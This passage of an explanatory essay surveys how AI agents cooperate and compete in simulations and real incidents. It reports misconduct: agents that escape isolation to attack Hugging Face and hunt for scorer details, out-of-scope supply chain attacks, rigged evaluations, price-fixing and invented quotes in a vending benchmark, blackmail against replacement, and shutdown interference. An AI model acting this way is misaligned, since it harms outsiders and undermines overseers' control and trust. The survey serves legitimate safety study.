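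The four models without built-in reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3, contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. But o3-mini's average contribution rose as its reasoning effort increased. At high effort, about two thirds of its contributions were 15 tokens or more, and nearly a third were 5 or fewer.

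The same comparison gives slight evidence of growing conflict. As o3-mini's effort increased, its contributions rose but its earnings fell, and at high effort it earned less than the 40 tokens agents would have earned by contributing nothing. Punishment seems to have used up more than the extra contributions were worth. This is closer to fighting than keeping one's own tokens is, because the agents were spending tokens to destroy each other's. However, the high-effort result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, also lost a lot to punishment. In the human experiment on which the researchers based the game, people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished.

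Both studies could have looked like tests to the models. Li and Shirado told the model that it was participating in a study, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mentioned a public goods game and an experiment in their instructions. Economics textbooks teach that a self-interested player contributes nothing in such a game, so a reasoning model may have been giving the textbook answer. In their written explanations, agents whose cooperation collapsed were 32 percentage points more likely to appeal to a Nash equilibrium than agents that became more cooperative, which fits this idea. But when the researchers presented the game as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly didn't.

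### A lake that five agents share

In other experiments, more capable models have shared a resource better. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If less than 5 tons remain, the population dies out.

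The agents can each catch 10 tons a month, 50 in total, without reducing the next month's stock. If one takes 20 and the others take 10 each, the remaining 40 tons grow back to only 80, and the agents can then take only 8 each without reducing the stock further. The greedy agent gained 10 tons but loses 2 in every later month. After five of those months it has lost as much as it gained, so even a selfish agent does better to hold back if it expects the others to keep to the limit.

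Piatti and colleagues also built versions with sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river. They ran each model five times in each version and counted how many of the 15 runs lasted a full year.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
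| Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B | 0 of 15 | 1.0 |

With so few runs, the order of the top three models means little, but the gap between them and the weakest models is large. The weakest models exhausted the resource in the first month. If overfishing counts as conflict, they were the least peaceful agents in the experiment, even though the researchers wrote the instructions to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation.

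*Cooperate or Collapse* attributes the agents' failures mostly to an inability to work out the long-term effects of taking too much. It tested this by prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and the resource lasted significantly longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the prompt, which tells each agent that the stock will shrink if everyone catches more than a given amount, so the agent no longer has to do the calculation that weaker models seemed unable to do. The improvement is good evidence that the failures came from incompetence, although telling an agent what happens if everyone overfishes may also appeal to its sense of fairness.

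Communication also reduced overuse by 21 percent, and about 62 percent of what the agents said was negotiation. Models that were better at forming beliefs about other agents tended to make the resource last longer, with a correlation of 0.83. One would expect negotiation and understanding other agents to matter if capable agents are better at making deals.

The results seem to conflict with the public goods studies because foresight has different effects in the two kinds of game. An agent that works through the payoffs of a public goods game played once will find that it does better by keeping its points, whereas in the lake game it will find that it does better by catching less, as long as the others hold back too. Larger networks similarly pushed behavior in opposite directions in Gathering and Wolfpack.

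Instructions could also disrupt cooperation. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted a year fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 to about 35. The newcomer was also based on GPT-4o, so it was no more capable than the others and differed only in its instructions. In at least one run, the others persuaded it to take less.

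### Understanding the limit and keeping to it

If weak models overfish only because they can't do the arithmetic, models that can do it should preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested this with eleven models, some of them from 2026. The agents drew on a shared pool as citizens, workers or peasants, in some cases under a boss or king with special powers. The researchers separately tested whether each model could choose a sustainable amount to take, calculate how fast the pool would regrow, detect misrepresentation and maximize its payoff over several rounds.

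GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on these questions and kept the pool going for a long time. But GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model o4-mini were nearly perfect on several questions, and their pools still ran out sooner. Poor arithmetic therefore explains only part of the overuse. A model might know the safe amount and take more because it doubts that others will hold back, because it wants more for itself, or because it fails to use what it knows when it has to act. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that share an energy supply, interprets their self-defeating overuse as a failure of coordination.

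*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates inability to cooperate from unwillingness more directly. In its experiments, a model loses nothing by helping another agent, so it has no selfish reason to refuse. Some models neglected the group's results even when instructed to cooperate, and more capable models sometimes cooperated less. Models that understood the task but didn't help others helped more when offered a tiny reward for it. Those that had trouble carrying out the task did better with an explicit procedure.

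The models' private reasoning suggested that many failures were deliberate, although it may not reveal what produced their choices. Agents came to describe the situation as a competition, though nobody had presented it as one. Scarcity can't explain this, because helping took nothing away from the helper. It looks more like the preference for outdoing others that Clifton worried training might produce. Li and Shirado make a related guess about reasoning models, tracing their techniques partly to programs that learned to win at poker, a zero-sum game, but they offer no direct evidence for it.

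The number of agents can also matter, even when their ability stays the same. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) examined strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games, including a public goods game and one with a shared resource. When the strategies competed over many generations in a simulation of cultural evolution, selfish ones came to dominate the larger groups in all three games, and welfare was low. In groups of four, competition between groups preserved some cooperation in the public goods and shared-resource games. A simple explanation is that one selfish member does more damage to a small group, which then loses out to other groups.

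In these simulations, selection changed how common each strategy was but didn't change the models, so an observer who saw only the rise in selfishness might have concluded that the agents were becoming more advanced. The games also allowed only two actions, and players were anonymous, so they couldn't build reputations, which are one of the main ways people keep each other honest.

### When an agent can starve

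In GovSim, "survival" refers to the lake, and an agent that catches too little doesn't die. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a GovSim resource to study a harsher situation, in which agents may have to change their rules or give up their lives as the supply fails.

A need to eat changes what agents with foresight should do. Suppose each of five agents needs 8 tons of fish a month to stay alive, and the stock has fallen to 60 tons. If they all eat, they leave 20 tons, which grow back to 40, and they eat all of that the next month. A group that looks only one month ahead would have two peaceful months and then starve, while a group that looks further ahead would see at once that the lake can support only three of them for long, and would have to decide who goes without.

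In this example, agents with more foresight would have a reason to fight two months earlier, but they would also have two more months to find another solution, such as a different source of food. If the lake had started with 80 tons, all five could have lived on it indefinitely by eating 8 tons each, and agents with foresight would have had a reason to keep the peace. The effect of ability therefore depends on whether the resource can still meet everyone's needs when the agents start to plan.

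### Vending machines side by side

The agents in Vending-Bench run a small business instead of playing an economic game. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which the company Andon Labs created. In the simulation, an AI agent runs a vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its score is usually the average of five runs.

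Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, the Arena, in which several agents manage machines at the same location. Futurism reports that this leads to price wars. Customers are the limited resource, and an agent can take them from its rivals by cutting prices, which reduces everyone's profit.

Suppose two machines sell a drink that costs them $1, and 60 customers a day buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $2.50, each sells 30 drinks and makes $45. If one cuts its price to $2.40, it sells 60 and makes $84. If the two then keep undercutting each other until both charge $1.10, each makes only $3. Both would therefore benefit from agreeing to keep prices high, but either could earn more by breaking the agreement until the other responds.

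Claude World, a website about Anthropic's Claude models, describes an Arena round in which Claude Opus 4.6 recruited three rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 took advantage of it. The agreement ended the fight between sellers at customers' expense. This resembles one outcome that bargaining theory allows, in which capable agents make peace and leave everyone else worse off.

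In a later round in July 2026, conflict was a poor guide to business success. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, the GPT model two and Kimi one. These counts would be easier to interpret alongside the number of truces each agent made, since an agent that makes few truces has few to break.

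Opus 5's conduct doesn't look like a misunderstanding. TechRepublic reports that the model recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing up products between sellers. It also invented quotes from competitors when bargaining with suppliers, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. Yet TechFeed notes that Anthropic had described it as having the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. The setting may explain the difference, since an agent in the Arena has rivals and little supervision.

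Successive Claude models don't show a steady trend either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had deceived others and sought power to win. Opus 4.8, released later, still joined price cartels, but less often. It was better aligned overall but performed worse. Andon Labs' subsequent *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models.

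Andon Labs blames training that rewards bad behavior, and thinks the models justify that behavior to themselves. This is an interpretation of what the models wrote, not the result of a controlled test of their training. Opus 4.8's weaker results fit two explanations. Cheating may be profitable in this benchmark, so an agent that avoids it earns less, or a less able business agent may find fewer chances to cheat. Distinguishing between these explanations would require changing a model's honesty without changing its skill.

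The benchmark's instructions also encourage conflict, because the goal is to end the year with as much money as possible. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, a trade article, reports that the models knew they were in a simulation and that their misconduct was worse when they competed in the Arena than when they ran a business alone. People also lie and betray each other in games without doing so at work, but according to the article, Andon's co-founder says it is less clear whether models reliably distinguish simulation from reality.

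A more informative version of the Arena would use the same models and change one condition at a time. Some agents could be instructed to obey competition law and keep their agreements, and some locations could have enough customers for every machine. If a model kept its truces when instructed to, its earlier betrayals would look more like obedience to a narrow goal than a result of its ability. If it kept them only when customers were plentiful, scarcity would be the better explanation, as it was for the agents that fired at each other over apples.

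## What frontier AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

The vending agents competed for customers because the benchmark put their machines side by side. In other settings, the most capable AI systems have several times taken things that belonged to someone else. An agent that does this is not necessarily seeking power. It may be overstepping its limits to finish an assigned task. It may be gathering access, money or computing power for later use. Or it may be competing with someone for a thing they can't both have. The timing claim is only about this last case.

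Suppose an agent translating a book breaks into another company's computer. If it does so only to get a dictionary stored there, it is overstepping, and giving it a dictionary would have prevented the break-in. If it also keeps the password in case a later job requires it, a dictionary would not have been enough. If the agent and the company both need the computer's processor that night, they are competing, and a second computer would end the competition. A break-in can have all three motives, but asking what would have prevented it usually shows which mattered most.

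### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at the AI evaluation organization METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated the attack. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave notes for each other on a shared software service. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

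Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever answered 198 of the 898 tasks correctly. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

The agents soon worked out a shortcut to the answers, but they thought the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

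Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
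| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent, although the investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Both motives come from the assigned task, so the disagreement matters little here. Most of the attack probably would not have happened if the tasks had been solvable, so it is mainly a case of overstepping.

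The agents were still in conflict with an outsider, Hugging Face. They ran their own code on its systems and downloaded four private code repositories, and some recognized that they had no permission. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The agents did little to fight back once Hugging Face cut off access on July 13. Some of those remaining noted that their credentials had stopped working, told the others, or decided to wait. But all the main coordinators had stopped running by then, so this is weak evidence of how the full group would have responded.

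### Why the agents helped each other

The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly cooperated with each other. Wijk and colleagues describe experiments in which an agent risked failing its own task to learn something useful to the others. Some agents recruited volunteers for these experiments and pressured them to keep their promises. One volunteer still had a very large budget but thought its own chances of success were poor, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The investigators saw no agents that used the others' work while contributing nothing.

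Cooperation was easy in this setting. OpenAI scored each agent on its own task, so one agent's success did not lower another's score. The agents mostly shared information, which they still had after passing it on. Stavrianos and Turner's theorem about opposed goals therefore does not apply to them. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to the improvised message board. If OpenAI had rewarded only the best-scoring agent, the same models might have hidden their discoveries.

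The agents did have disputes when they depended on something they could spoil for each other. One agent asked the others to leave some shared work alone, found that another agent had changed it, and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious. To manage such problems, the agents invented owners, holds and vetoes, and later added digital signatures to prove who had sent a message. When a file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner thanked it on returning.

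One agent came close to guarding a scarce resource. It considered keeping a technique to itself until it had read the records it wanted, because if many other agents used the technique, the service might close the gap that made it possible. Earlier, on July 4, agents had sent so much traffic to a shared service that it stopped working. Like the fishing agents in GovSim, they exhausted a shared resource, but there is no sign that they were trying to keep it from one another.

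OpenAI found that agents used the message board more often when it allowed them more reasoning. Out-of-bounds probing also became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack. OpenAI had sometimes accidentally rewarded such behavior, so the increase may reflect greater skill, the effect of those rewards, or both.

The instructions and software around a model mattered at least as much. In preliminary tests after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its public products. The underlying model was no less capable in these tests, so high capability was not enough to cause the break-ins.

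### When a group does what a single agent would not

Cooperation among agents can make things worse for everyone else. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents from the same model on ten consulting tasks and two software-writing tasks. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one, and the teams did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one.

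In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory, and instead proposed programs to improve people's finances. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of agents based on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

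Part of the reason was the division of labor. In the software teams, each agent solved its own piece and none kept track of the ethical goal. In the consulting teams, some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations. Shen and colleagues did not test competition over resources, but their result suggests how agents that get along could still take from outsiders.

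The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. Other companies' models also showed a smaller gap, though their ethics scores were lower to begin with. The newer and generally more capable Claude model did not have a larger gap, and the difference may have come from its safety training.

### What a gap between two models can show

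The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a similar incident later in July 2026. AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

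In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to persuade a volunteer who maintained public software to accept a harmful change. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, does not settle how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people. OpenAI says AISI had listed which networks were in scope but had not explained how the agents could use the internet, so unclear instructions may have contributed.

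AISI then built a simulation to test for this behavior. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models. A supply chain attack harms its targets through software they rely on. The targets here were outside the scope of the assigned test.

| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
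| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The rate of completed attacks depends on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds, so the table alone doesn't show whether more capable models are more willing to attack. For example, if Sol and Astra were equally willing and both tried in 30 percent of runs, but Sol succeeded in 21 percent of its attempts and Astra in 97 percent, their rates would be about 6 and 29 percent. If both always succeeded, the same rates would mean that Astra tried between four and five times as often.

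Separate evidence suggests that Astra is much better at such work. AISI also built Zero Energy, a small simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted weakness, and asked models to gain control of part of it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Differences in skill could therefore explain much of the gap in completed supply chain attacks. They may not explain all of it, because AISI found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, including creating fake identities to deceive developers.

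The Zero Energy runs also show how greater ability can make taking something cheaper. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful attack cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If a target were worth $300 to an attacker, GPT-6.2 Astra would make attacking it worthwhile, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. A real attack would cost more, because no human defenders responded in the test and a setup error gave the AI models more initial access than AISI intended. The AI models were also told to attack, so the test did not show whether they would choose to.

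Instructions also affected the models' behavior in the supply chain simulation. Even after AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so confusion about the limits can't be the whole explanation. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Help Net Security also reports AISI's main reservation, that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

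However, OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in tests of realistic browsing and office settings, such as making unauthorized transactions or getting around controls. In the system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks, OpenAI also describes Astra as better at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, which do appear in the system card.

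Both sets of results could be correct, because a model might respect limits better in ordinary work and still cross them more effectively when an assigned challenge rewards it. Comparing three models from one company can't isolate the effect of ability from the effects of everything else that changed between them. To isolate it, researchers would have to train versions of one model to different skill levels, keep the rest of their training the same, and count attempts separately from successes.

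All these attacks served an assigned challenge, so they are also cases of overstepping, as is most cheating on tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent of tests. AISI counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to reach the goal as cheating, whether or not anyone else loses anything.

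### Power and survival beyond the task

Clear cases of an AI system gathering power for later use are harder to find. The Hugging Face agents come closest, because 66 of the 100 joiners showed interest in shared infrastructure or login details, and some in general abilities that might help their peers. By July 13, agents had also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal software service, although Wijk and colleagues don't know whether or how the agents used it.

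An agent whose run ends when it submits an answer has little reason to save anything for itself. But the agents sometimes planned beyond their own runs. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that second agent then organized hundreds of others. The group could keep working after some of its members' runs had ended, but its goal was still to pass the test.

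The systems also showed little sign of the patience that a treacherous turn requires. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about fooling automated checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. The researchers warn that their search could have missed stronger examples.

Tests of self-preservation concern a different kind of power, an agent's ability to stay in operation. The best known is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, a model with an assigned goal discovered that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. These five models came from five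 companies, so the behavior was not specific to one company's training.

Researchers disagree about what this shows. In their written reasoning, the models often weighed the threat to their goal and acknowledged that blackmail was wrong, which suggests that they were pursuing a goal strategically. But Lynch and colleagues had presented the threat and the secret together and left few other options, so a model might simply have been continuing the story in the obvious way. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This is evidence against the idea that it was performing for its testers, though a model playing a character would also treat the story as real.

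Unclear instructions seem to explain another result from 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, had OpenAI's o3 work through a series of math problems and warned it that a shutdown was coming. The model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when Palisade explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, then clarified that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, and the model stopped interfering. It had probably been trying to complete its task, which makes this a case of overstepping.

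The blackmail is a better candidate for power-seeking because the models were trying to keep a position from which they could act later. But the position mattered partly because of an assigned goal, and the models and the executive were not competing for a resource. The blackmail supports the older idea that survival is useful for many goals more than it supports the conjecture's claim about when agents start fighting over resources.

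### Agents with incompatible assignments

Anthropic has also tested what happens when agents can't all succeed. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment in which the company gave several Claude agents access to the same codebase and instructions to convert it into different programming languages. Anderson reports that the agents tried to stop and shut down one another, and that some escalated to sabotage with increasingly aggressive software that copied itself.

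Of these cases, this one comes closest to agents fighting over a resource. All the agents needed control of the same code, and if one converted it to its assigned language, the others failed. They were also skilled enough to damage each other's work, which weaker systems might not be. But they were fighting because of the assignments Anthropic gave them, and the experiment, as Anderson describes it, doesn't compare stronger and weaker models, so it doesn't show that less advanced agents would have been more peaceful.

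Training may matter more. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced Claude's lies, cartels and threats in the vending machine Arena to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. He writes that the behavior disappeared in Opus 4.8, which didn't receive this training, whereas Andon Labs found only a reduction. Training an agent to resist exploitation may also teach it to exploit others.

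The fight over the code might also have been avoidable. Code is easy to copy, so if separate versions were acceptable, each agent could have converted its own copy. Land, electricity and processor time can't be copied, so agents that together want more than is available would have to share, trade or fight.
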